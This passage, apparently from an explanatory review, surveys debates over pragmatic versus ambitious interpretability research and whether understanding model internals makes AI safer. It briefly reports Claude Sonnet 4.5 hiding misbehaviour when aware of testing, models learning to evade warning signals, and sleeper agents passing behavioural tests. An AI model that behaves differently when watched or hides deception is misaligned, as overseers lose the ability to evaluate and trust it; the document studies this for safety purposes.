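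Nanda's team now picks a task with a measurable result that stands in for a real safety goal (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). The example it holds up is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in certain tests until researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Nanda stresses that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

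One commenter on the essay objected that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would prove useful, and that expecting a practical benefit from every project discourages such work. A defender answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The team still allows curiosity-driven projects if they return to a measurable task before they become long digressions. It also doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time. Its claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good, which is much easier to defend than a claim that ambitious work can't succeed.

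*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing to pursue a full understanding of models. The author compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. As evidence of progress, the author cites OpenAI's sparse transformers, in which a circuit of half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour about as complex as the Mary-and-John task. The next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018.

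A commenter doubted that any person could fully understand a large model, because it contains so much detail about the world. Examining only the relevant part wouldn't solve this, since something elsewhere in the model could always invalidate the answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 make this a practical problem. The author concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Another commenter added that AI could do much of the work, and that simpler methods also have a weakness, because relying on a warning signal gives models an incentive to hide whatever triggers it. This weakness is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, although it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

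Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives further reasons for hope. Unlike biologists, interpretability researchers can measure everything in the system they study and repeat any experiment. The company's best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on the problem full time. It admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ever be explained. The advantage of complete access is also limited, because the AuditBench investigator often had a relevant clue but failed to interpret it.

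### Does understanding make models safer?

In their 2026 survey of this question, Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have mostly assumed that the findings explain the capabilities that matter for safety, and have hardly tested the assumption. They regard interpretability as one layer of protection among several, alongside behavioural tests and safety training.

Critics also think that interpretability can make people less safe by making them overconfident. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Even careful work can be incomplete. For example, researchers studied networks far smaller than an LLM that had learned a family of mathematical operations related to modular addition. One group explained the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another,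 and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed part of it.

If developers could guarantee a model's safety by other means, they might not need to understand how it works. Barez and colleagues say that better training may eventually remove some of the failures that now require examining a model's internals. But they think this analysis is likely to remain indispensable for now, because models such as sleeper agents can pass every ordinary test of behaviour. They recommend that researchers state exactly how much of a model they have examined. For example, a report should say that there was no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that the model has none.
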